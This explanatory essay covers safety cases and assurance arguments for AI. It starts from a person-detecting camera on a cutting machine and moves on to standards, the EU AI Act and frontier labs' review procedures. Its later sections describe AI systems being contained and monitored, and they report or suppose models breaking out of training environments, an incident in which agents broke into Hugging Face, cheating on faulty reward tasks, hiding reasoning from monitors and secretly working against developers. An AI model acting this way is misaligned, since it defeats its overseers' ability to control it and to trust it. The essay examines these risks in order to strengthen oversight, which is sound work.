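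In the third case, the supplier has filled in every place in a pattern but has not run any trials. One box now reads "The camera misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who enter by crawling". This is still only a target, though it looks like a finding because authors word claims the same way before and after testing them. The filled-in pattern is a useful plan, since the factory can see what the supplier intends to show and object if something is missing, but it gives no reason to believe that the camera works. Under ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, the supplier doesn't yet have a complete case.

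Finally, suppose two suppliers use the same pattern and both report that their cameras missed nobody. One ran 2,995 trials for each kind of entry and the other ran 300. Their diagrams are identical, but 300 trials support only the claim that the camera misses fewer than about 1 person in 100. A network that misses 1 in 200, five times the limit, would still have a 22% chance of missing nobody in 300 trials. The camera with fewer trials may still be the better one, but its supplier hasn't shown that. Because both suppliers used the same respected pattern, the pattern doesn't help the factory choose between them.

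### When a regulator makes a pattern mandatory

These distinctions are hardest to keep when a regulator requires every supplier to submit a safety case that follows a particular pattern. Submitting such a case is then a specified requirement, which an assessor can check like any other. Some standards already have a similar requirement. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first standards on AI and safety, including ANSI/UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles and ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, require developers to write an assurance argument.

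The first edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 stated that "an assurance case conforms" if it meets the requirements on structure, contents and outcomes (ISO, 2011). An assessor applying that clause would confirm the conformity of the case rather than of the camera. The current edition no longer has the clause, but it still calls for records showing that the case's authors fulfilled its requirements. An assessor could work through these requirements as follows.

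| What the assessor can confirm | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Every branch ends in evidence | Whether the evidence is enough |
| Each item of evidence comes with its uncertainty | Whether the uncertainty is small enough |
| Each term has one definition | Whether "injury" should include deep cuts |
| The authors mapped their layout to the standard's structure | Whether they overlooked a hazard |

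A supplier could even write that the laboratory never calibrated its clock and that the stopping times may be wrong by half. That entry would meet the requirement to state the uncertainty, but it would make the argument fail.

An assessor who confirms that a case conforms to the standard has confirmed only its form, because ISO sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. This holds even though the standard's definition calls for a "convincing and sound argument", which a strict reader might take to mean that an unsound case can't conform.

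A regulator that wants more can require a sound argument, but then the assessor has to do everything a reviewer of a safety case does, and two careful assessors may disagree. To make that judgement manageable for notified bodies, Locherer and colleagues propose an "efficient" assurance argument, which would let an assessor see easily whether the risk is tolerable without retesting the whole system. Such an argument needs claims precise enough to measure, checkable models and assumptions, rigorous reasoning, and tools and methods that engineers already know and have qualified. The assessor would examine claims, arguments and items of evidence in isolation.

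Precise claims would help any assessor. Examining the parts in isolation is riskier, because an assessor could check every hazard on the list without noticing that the sun in the factory's window is missing from it. Locherer and colleagues base their proposal on an analysis of the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and note the lack of systematic methods that notified bodies accept for AI. They concede that turning a safety requirement into a measurable property of a model is very difficult.

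### The dispute over fixed standards

Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators go further and turn the contents of good safety cases into rules. Regulators would first publish guidelines on how they will assess safety cases, then convert these into "hard standards", which are clear-cut requirements that a system either meets or doesn't. The paper's example from aviation is a rule that a navigation system must locate the aircraft to within 10 nautical miles, with a specified reliability. Clymer and colleagues think such rules are more objective than guidelines and make developers more accountable.

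Feakins and colleagues object that hard standards are rigid and static, while a safety case has to change with its system. If a regulator turns the arguments into fixed rules, it gives up the flexibility that justified using safety cases and returns to the prescriptive approach they replaced.

The argument for fixed standards is that they make products easier to compare and requirements easier to enforce. A buyer, journalist or court can't compare three suppliers' cameras if each supplier chooses its own limit and its own definition of a miss, but can if all three must miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 people under the same test. Buhl and colleagues add that rules are usually public and short enough for outsiders to scrutinise, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret. Rules also give developers more legal certainty and often cost them less. An inspector who has to prove that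 an argument isn't compelling faces a much longer dispute than one who can point to a failed test.

The case against is that a rule can fit one system and fail badly on another. The limit of 1 in 1,000 suits a machine that people approach five times a year while the blade is turning. At a machine that they approach five times an hour, for 2,000 working hours a year, there are 10,000 entries. If 1 in 10 of the people the camera misses touches the blade, the expected number of injuries is

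10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 per year

The camera would meet the standard and injure about one worker a year. Buhl and colleagues also warn that regulators may find it hard to update rules, and that developers have no incentive to do better than the rules require. They consider safety cases preferable where experts don't know which precautions work, developers know much more than regulators, and only a few well-funded companies are affected. They think these conditions probably hold for frontier AI, though they doubt that the number of companies will stay small. They don't claim that safety cases are harder to abuse than rules, which have loopholes, because a reviewer relying only on judgement may accept an inadequate safety case.

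The two sides are closer than they first appear. Clymer and colleagues recommend hard standards "where appropriate" in their list of recommendations, but "to the greatest extent possible" in the accompanying explanation. Feakins and colleagues could accept much of the weaker "where appropriate" version, since they call for industry standards on particular components or hazards. Their model is the safety integrity levels used for cars, grades that determine how much a safety function must reduce a risk. They want such standards to support a safety case, and acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about integrity levels.

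Regulators do less damage by requiring a claim that is independent of the implementation than by requiring a particular method of supporting it. A rule that every sensor must complete 2,995 trials would force a laser scanner's supplier to run them even where geometry gives better evidence. A limit on how often a sensor may miss someone works for both technologies, provided the limit depends on how often people enter.

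Clymer and colleagues also ask regulators to state the argument behind each hard standard, which makes bad standards easier to find. In their example, Anthropic had committed to securing its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the models could survive and copy themselves on the internet. Clymer and colleagues justify this commitment by arguing that AI systems are probably safe if they can't replicate on their own, or if their weights are secure and somebody monitors them well enough. But a model that can't copy itself might still help a person attack a power grid. Readers can see that the argument covers only some of the dangers, which they couldn't tell from the commitment alone.

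### The AI Act's requirement of acceptable risk

The AI Act seems to make conformity and safety hard to distinguish. Its Article 9(5), as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". If acceptable risk is a specified requirement, an assessor who confirms conformity apparently also confirms that the system is safe enough.

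The objection is partly right. To check this requirement properly, an assessor has to ask whether the provider found the hazards, whether the evidence supports the estimated risks, and whether those risks are acceptable, both individually and combined. The assessor also has to check that the provider eliminated or reduced risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", added safeguards where appropriate for risks it couldn't eliminate, and gave users the information they need. A good safety case would answer most of these questions.

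However, the article doesn't define "acceptable". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, written while the law was under negotiation, called the Commission's original approach unworkable and supported amendments to add reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the act using proportionality and the ALARP principle.

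Two assessors who interpret the requirement differently could reach opposite decisions on the same software. Suppose the provider of X-ray software could catch a few more fractures a year by running five separately trained networks on every image, at a cost no hospital could pay. This is technically feasible, so a literal reading seems to require it. Under ALARP, the provider could leave it out because the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

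Even if the assessor judges the risk well, a conformity assessment differs from a safety case in several ways. Acceptable risk is one requirement among many, so a safe system that doesn't keep logs still fails. Where the provider assesses its own system, as with recruitment software, no outsider has to agree that the risk is acceptable before the system is sold. The provider must document its risk management, but it doesn't have to write an argument that connects each test to the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. It could list 40 risks in a spreadsheet and mark each one "acceptable". An assessor might reject that, but would first have to reconstruct the missing reasoning.

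Article 82 also shows that compliance with the act isn't meant to be proof of safety, since the article gives authorities the power to act against compliant systems that are dangerous. Such a system may be dangerous because the provider judged a risk acceptable in good faith and was wrong, or because a new risk appeared after the assessment.

### What a developer may truthfully say

A developer that has used a pattern may say so, as long as the statement makes clear who examined what. The following examples use a fictional pattern called P.

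| What happened | Accurate wording | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier filled in the pattern but has no results | "We plan to argue that the camera is safe using pattern P. Trials start in May." | "Designed to the P safety standard" |
| The supplier finished the case, and no outsider has read it | "We have written a safety case for version 3.2 in this hall, based on pattern P." | "P-approved" |
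| The supplier checked the form of the case against ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 | "We declare that our safety case meets the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2." | "An ISO 15026-certified camera" |
| An outside engineer reviewed the case | "An independent engineer reviewed the case in March and accepted all but two claims. The report is attached." | "Independently certified as safe" |
| A notified body examined a specimen | "The notified body certified that this type meets the requirements listed in the certificate." | "Certified safe for your factory" |

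"Certified" should be used only where an independent body has attested that specified requirements are met. "Compliant" should come with the name of the requirements, because a camera, a safety case and a company's management system can each comply with something different. Locherer and colleagues use "certifiable" for the conclusion an assessor should be able to draw from a good argument, but when a supplier applies the word to its own product, it is only a prediction. "Approved" suggests that somebody had the authority to refuse, so it doesn't suit a published pattern, which people can use without asking its author for permission.

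A statement can also mislead by leaving out its limits. "We have a safety case for the camera" may be true only of version 3.2 in a hall with trained adults, but someone at a school workshop who reads the sentence on a website cannot know that. The supplier should state the version, the operating context, the date, who reviewed the case, and how buyers can read it.

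## Who asks for safety cases, and what approval bodies do with them

The operator of a British oil platform must write a safety case, and a regulator must accept it before the platform can run. The camera's supplier has no such duty. Locherer and colleagues note that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act mentions safety cases, so a notified body that receives one has to decide how much weight to give it. Standards for self-driving cars call for a safety case. In 2026, OpenAI began asking its staff for one before they train its most capable models.

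### Why machine makers rarely write one

Manufacturers have built AI systems that monitor the danger zone of a circular saw, but so far only as assistance functions, which add to the saw's ordinary protection. In *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) expect some of these to become safety functions, on which the worker's protection depends. Three of the four work for German federal agencies, two of them for the institute for occupational safety.

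They report that safety cases are rare in machinery. The main standards for safety-related controls, ISO 13849 and IEC 61508, don't cover them. Neither does ISO 12100, the main standard for assessing a machine's risks, although the hazard list from that assessment could be useful in a safety case. Locherer and colleagues include ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, among the documents that require an assurance argument, but Wolny and colleagues say it doesn't cover safety cases. In either case, an ISO technical report only gives information, so it can't require anyone to write a safety case.

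Wolny and colleagues think machine makers need safety cases because neither the Machinery Regulation nor the AI Act explains why a machine that meets all its requirements is safe. Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements. For a camera that detects people near a machine's blade, the annex might match a test with a crouching dummy to the duty to protect those people. It wouldn't explain why tests with standing and crouching dummies are enough, when people also crawl. A safety case has to explain this, whether or not a standard exists.

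Locherer and colleagues also take the narrower reading of "self-evolving behaviour" in the Machinery Regulation, which covers only systems that keep learning after sale. The factory's camera could then need an outside assessment one year but not the next, because a committee had finished a harmonised standard in between. They want the legislator to clarify the phrase.

### The two lines of argument in ExamAI

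ExamAI, a German research project, proposed a way to test AI systems using safety cases. Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs of the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering describe it in an article for KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation. The safety case makes two independent arguments. The first is that the developer chose the most effective combination of precautions and implemented them as well as practicable, taking costs into account. The second, backed by quantitative evidence, is that the resulting reduction in risk is enough.

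For the camera, the first line would record that the supplier considered better lighting, a second camera and more training pictures, and which of these it rejected and why. The second would contain the trials. The two lines correspond to the ALARP test and the fixed limit in the cutting machine's safety case.

Adler and Kläs point out that AMLAS, the York method for machine-learning components, gives procedures for building an argument but doesn't define "sufficiently safe". Wolny and colleagues, who include Adler, describe another problem that Kläs and others found when they applied AMLAS. A claim about sufficient safety eventually divides into claims that the training data are good enough and that the trained model is correct enough. But how good the data must be depends on how much the model can learn from them. For example, a model that works well with poor images needs fewer good ones.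 Two reviewers who each assessed one of these claims would therefore have to consult each other to finish.

Adler and Kläs advise regulators to write requirements for the claims at the top of a safety case and leave the lower ones open, which would help keep the requirements independent of the implementation. They also want governments to fund research on safety cases and help the researchers take part in standardisation.

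### The efficient assurance argument

Locherer and three colleagues call their proposal the "missing link" between AI and approval by a notified body. Two of the four work for ifm electronic, a sensor manufacturer. The efficient argument comes from conventional software and is used so the assessor doesn't have to retest the whole system. The table applies the argument's four characteristics to the camera.

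| Characteristic | What the developer does | For the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance-driven development and reusable artefacts | Builds the argument along with the system, using tools and methods that somebody has already qualified | Uses a neural-network library that engineers have already checked for safety work |
| Precise claims | Turns each safety requirement into a measurable property of the model | Sets a limit of 1 missed person in 1,000 for each kind of entry |
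| Validatable models and assumptions | Chooses a model, and describes its task and surroundings, so that an assessor can understand and check them | Prefers a small network to a large one, and states the range of lighting |
| Rigorous chain of reasoning and evidence | Justifies each division of a claim and supplies evidence that supports a risk estimate | Explains why walking, crouching and crawling cover all entries |

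Development starts with a hazard analysis. The team designs the system, tests it where it will be used and looks for triggering conditions, circumstances that make it behave dangerously, such as low sun through the factory window. The team changes the design to deal with each condition and tests again, until the remaining risk is tolerable. Testing will miss some conditions, so monitoring continues after the sale.

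Locherer and colleagues then compare the argument with the documents that the two laws require.

| Legal requirement | What the efficient argument contributes |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation under the Machinery Regulation | The division of claims explains how the safety-related software meets its requirements |
| Technical documentation under the AI Act | The claims, with their assumptions and context, describe the system's purpose, abilities and limits |
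| Risk management | The cycle of hazard analysis, design and testing |
| Quality management | The development process and its procedures for data and testing |
| Record-keeping | The measurements that support each claim |
| Monitoring after sale | Indicators that check whether the claims remain true |

A well-divided argument might also protect trade secrets, because the supplier could show an assessor only the branch that explains the safety-related software.

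The comparison predates the Digital Omnibus but should still be useful, because the Commission has to write similar requirements into the Machinery Regulation. Some matches are looser than others. For instance, the AI Act's record-keeping rule requires automatic logs while a system runs, but a measurable claim doesn't provide these logs unless engineers also build the logging.

Even a perfect match would show only that the same files can serve both purposes. Wolny and colleagues warn that following the available guidance on safety cases can hardly guarantee a strong argument, or one that notified bodies will accept. The problem Kläs found in AMLAS also affects this proposal, because an assessor can't examine each claim in isolation, as intended, when what counts as "good enough" in one branch of the argument depends on another branch.

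### Five missed images in a row

Locherer and colleagues recommend using safety performance indicators to check the argument while the system is in use, which Cârlan and colleagues also proposed for frontier AI. One indicator would give a warning if a person-detection system failed to recognise somebody in five successive images. The team would then look for the cause and update the system if necessary.

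The number of missed images that triggers the indicator has to fit the claim. The factory's camera takes 30 images a second, and its network must recognise a person in at least one of the first four. If the network first recognised somebody in the fifth, it would break that requirement without triggering the indicator. A warning after two missed images would reveal a decline in the network's performance sooner, but would also lead to more investigations.

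The system also needs a way to detect that it missed someone. If the network first recognises a person when they are already in the middle of the zone, software can check the earlier images and count those in which the network missed them. The factory would have to keep the pressure mat from the trials to record people the network never recognises.

Serious misses may also be too rare to count. If people enter five times a year while the blade is turning, a network that misses 1 person in 1,000 would miss one every 200 years on average. If it became ten times worse, the factory might still wait 20 years for the first miss. Counting misses while the blade is stopped would help. If workers enter the stopped machine 20 times a day on 250 days a year, that makes 5,000 entries a year, and a network that became ten times worse would go from 5 expected misses a year to 50. The safety case would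 then need a claim that people enter a stopped machine in much the same way as a running one. That claim may be false if most people who enter the stopped machine are there to sweep the floor.

### How a notified body might test the camera

Assessors of conventional sensors sometimes use fixed tests, such as checking whether the sensor detects a black cylinder. This suits a laser scanner, because a dark cylinder reflects light much like a leg in dark trousers. Locherer and colleagues point out that a neural network can learn to pass such a test. If a supplier trained it on pictures of black cylinders, it might detect every cylinder but still miss people.

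One remedy they suggest is for the certification authority to create a representative set of test data that suppliers never see. Such a set could check the network, but not the brake or the position of the camera in the hall. It would also become less reliable if suppliers could try as often as they liked. Suppose a network that misses slightly too many people has a 5% chance of passing. If a supplier submits ten such networks and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

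1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

The authority would therefore have to count every attempt. Locherer and colleagues also suggest that assessors could supervise a project closely during development, or that test rules could name models and methods that experts understand well. Through supervision, assessors would learn more about the reasoning behind the design, but they may find it harder to reject the result after following a project for a year.

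Smaller companies may lack the money and staff for this work, while large ones can spread the cost of qualified tools over many products. The customer also has to help, because monitoring needs equipment in the factory and a way to install updates. Locherer and colleagues propose a shared catalogue of which models work well for which tasks and surroundings, with the known risks and suitable indicators for each.

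Wolny and colleagues would start with one public example, because in 2025 they knew of no detailed safety case for AI in machinery. Anyone could raise objections to it, record the replies and compare different ways of arguing for the same conclusion. A small supplier could learn from it which objections to expect. Neither paper reports that a notified body has approved a product based on such an argument, so both proposals still need a trial with a real product and assessor.

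### What the standards for self-driving cars ask for

Carmakers have more guidance. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, makes the safety case a key deliverable and describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Locherer and colleagues say the document also contains a skeleton argument for an AI system, a dataset life cycle and a safety analysis procedure, which they would use when an indicator gives a warning.

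UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous product. According to Wolny and colleagues, it focuses on road vehicles but is based on a general framework for autonomous systems. It is meant to ensure that the developer has considered safety thoroughly enough, and it emphasizes a reasonably complete and well-formed safety case.

A safety case can use these standards together. For a driverless taxi, ISO 26262 covers faults such as a broken sensor cable. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as a camera facing low sun. An argument based on ISO/PAS 8800 could support the claim that the taxi's network recognises pedestrians. An assessor using UL 4600 would look at the whole case and might ask why it doesn't cover a passenger opening the door in moving traffic.

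Wolny and colleagues describe the newer standards as guidance on which topics to address, how to deal with them and which pitfalls to avoid. An assessor can check most of that from the documents. As with ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, though, the assessor still has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough.

They also describe a way to strengthen a weak argument gradually. The developer starts with a few vehicles and a human safety supervisor, collects data on the assumptions in the safety case, and adds vehicles or reduces supervision as the evidence improves. For example, a taxi company would need to drive about 300,000 kilometres without a serious failure to show, at 95% confidence, that its cars would cause fewer than 1 in 100,000 kilometres. Ten cars each driving 200 kilometres a day would cover that distance in 150 days.

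The supervisor complicates the count, because if she brakes before the car reaches a pedestrian, nobody is hurt, but the car might have hit the pedestrian without her. If the company ignores these interventions, the record mostly reflects her driving. It has to replay each one and estimate what would have happened without her, or else count them all as failures.

The same approach could work for the cutting machine. The factory could keep its light curtain and run the camera alongside it for a year, with only the light curtain controlling the brake. Every entry that the curtain detects and the camera misses would be evidence against the camera but would not put anyone in danger.

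### OpenAI's guidelines for training

Among frontier developers, OpenAI has described its plans for safety cases in the most detail in recent months. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

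The technical guidelines cover three areas. To train a model to behave as intended, staff and AI agents look for faulty tasks that reward cheating, because these teach the model to cheat. To contain it, OpenAI isolates the training environment and has models try to break out. To monitor it, software watches for misbehaviour and alerts a person on call. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not how staff or customers use a finished model.

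According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissent with an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to reply. The head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. The run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

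This resembles the search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0, and it gives the reviewers more power than they had before. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. Giving each reviewer a veto makes it harder to overrule the most worried one, but all three reviewers are executives of the company that wants the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff.

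He welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. Among other things, he worries about the practice of listing risks one by one, which can miss a hazard. He also wants OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. If a model tried to escape 500 times and the last safeguard stopped it every time, a count of successful escapes would be zero.

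Most of the guidelines name precautions, and a safety case would need an argument that these are sufficient in combination. For example, containment and monitoring could fail together, because a model capable enough to find a hole in its containment may also be capable enough to hide the discovery from the monitor.

### From an aspiration to a procedure

Seven weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had "introduced new processes such as safety cases". It divides a model's life into research, employee use and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

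The two statements are compatible because a company can introduce a procedure for writing safety cases while its documents still fall short of the standard it hopes to reach. An outsider would need to read a safety case to judge how far short it falls. The disclosure that 卜 describes concerns serious incidents. OpenAI is to publish the findings of its investigations and the improvements it makes, and to notify affected outsiders as soon as possible. The board's safety committee and auditors get access to the safety cases themselves.

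A written dissent is useful only if employees feel free to write a harsh one. By 9 October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Whichever account is right, a reviewer of OpenAI's safety cases has reason to ask how many dissents led to a change or stopped a run.

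### What the outside assessors examine

In November, OpenAI also gave Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce access to its internal work (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire analyses models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo examines whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

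Apollo's assignment looks most like part of a safety case. As quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, it will assess four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

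The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could hide its reasoning, testers and employees might see nothing wrong even though it was working against them. Apollo therefore needs evidence for the fourth claim that doesn't rely on their having seen nothing wrong. For example, researchers could train a model to hide something and test whether the monitor finds it.

Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers may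 therefore see a claim and Apollo's verdict on it without the evidence behind that verdict.

OpenAI says the assessments complement its safety cases. Each assessment covers part of what a safety case would have to show, but none of the four assessors is described as judging a complete case. thezvi praises the choice of assessors but says they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

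### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's 2025 policy required something close to a safety case. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, the company was to develop an "affirmative case" that identified the most immediate and relevant risks from models with misaligned goals and explained how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. High-risk cases went to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. The argument had to cover only the most immediate and relevant risks, so Anthropic could leave out a hazard it considered remote. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy around documents it calls Risk Reports.

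In the same comparison, Google DeepMind's internal councils, such as its AGI Safety Council, review and approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold. The plan describes the steps the company will take, and it becomes a safety case only if it also includes an argument that those steps will make the risk acceptable. A dangerous model that stays below the threshold in the tests would not trigger this review.

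At both companies, as at OpenAI, members of the organisation or its governing bodies approve the document, whereas the safety case for a British oil platform also has to satisfy HSE.

### What laws ask reviewers to judge

Laws on frontier AI have begun to require documents that overlap with a safety case. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework treats California's "catastrophic" risks and the EU's "systemic" risks together. OpenAI applies it to released models and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might get around human oversight. The new safety cases for training start earlier, before a model is released or used internally.

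California's act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Checking compliance mainly means comparing the company's conduct with its own promises. The EU's code, which companies sign voluntarily, requires more of an argument. Before putting a model on the market, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why the remaining systemic risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold. The AI Office reads the report to decide whether the developer has met its legal duties, but to do that properly it has to assess whether the argument about risk is sound.

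Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit's value as evidence of safety depends on what the auditor has to judge. Suppose the supplier of the factory's assistant promises to release a model only if at most 5 in 100 attempts get it to explain how to bypass the lock on the blade. Testers succeed in 4 of 100 attempts.

| What the auditor judges | Verdict on the assistant |
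|---|---|
| Whether the supplier followed its own policy | It did, because 4 is below 5 |
| Whether it obeyed a law that requires it to publish a policy and follow it | It did |
| Whether the assistant is safe enough for the factory | Probably not: if workers try 50 times a year, it would explain the bypass about twice |

All three auditors could be competent and honest. If a company reports only that "an independent auditor found no violations", readers can't tell which question the auditor answered. A strict policy makes the first kind of audit more valuable, but it also gives a cautious company more chances to fail than a rival that promised little would have.

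### Plans for a common standard

Common standards could remove that disadvantage. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), as thezvi reported in September. OpenAI has argued that standards can provide shared definitions of high-quality evidence and a minimum level of rigour for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. Safety cases for AI currently lack both, so two developers can use "evidence" to mean very different amounts of testing.

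Another OpenAI proposal would require companies to show adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site. At the first threshold, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. OpenAI left open who would enforce the requirement and what part governments would play.

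To set the thresholds, OpenAI favours perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which it processes in pieces called tokens. If the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8, and a lower number means better prediction. More exactly, for a text of *n* tokens to which the model gives a total probability *P*,

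perplexity = *P*^(−1/*n*)

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexity figures hard to compare. Suppose two models both give a passage a total probability of 1 in 2⁶⁰, so they predict it equally well. If one company divides the passage into 20 tokens, its model's perplexity is 2³, or 8. If the other divides it into 30, its model's perplexity is 2², or 4. With a threshold of 5, only the second company would have to show its safeguards.

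OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. A standards body could make the values comparable by setting one text for all companies and counting perplexity per letter instead of per token. It would still need other tests for abilities that a model gains from reasoning or tools.

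SAFA's founders would also have to meet its standards. They know the technology better than anyone else, but each has an interest in setting thresholds above what its next model will reach. A regulator that relied on such a standard would need to ask why the threshold was set where it is, and have someone outside the three companies check the answer.
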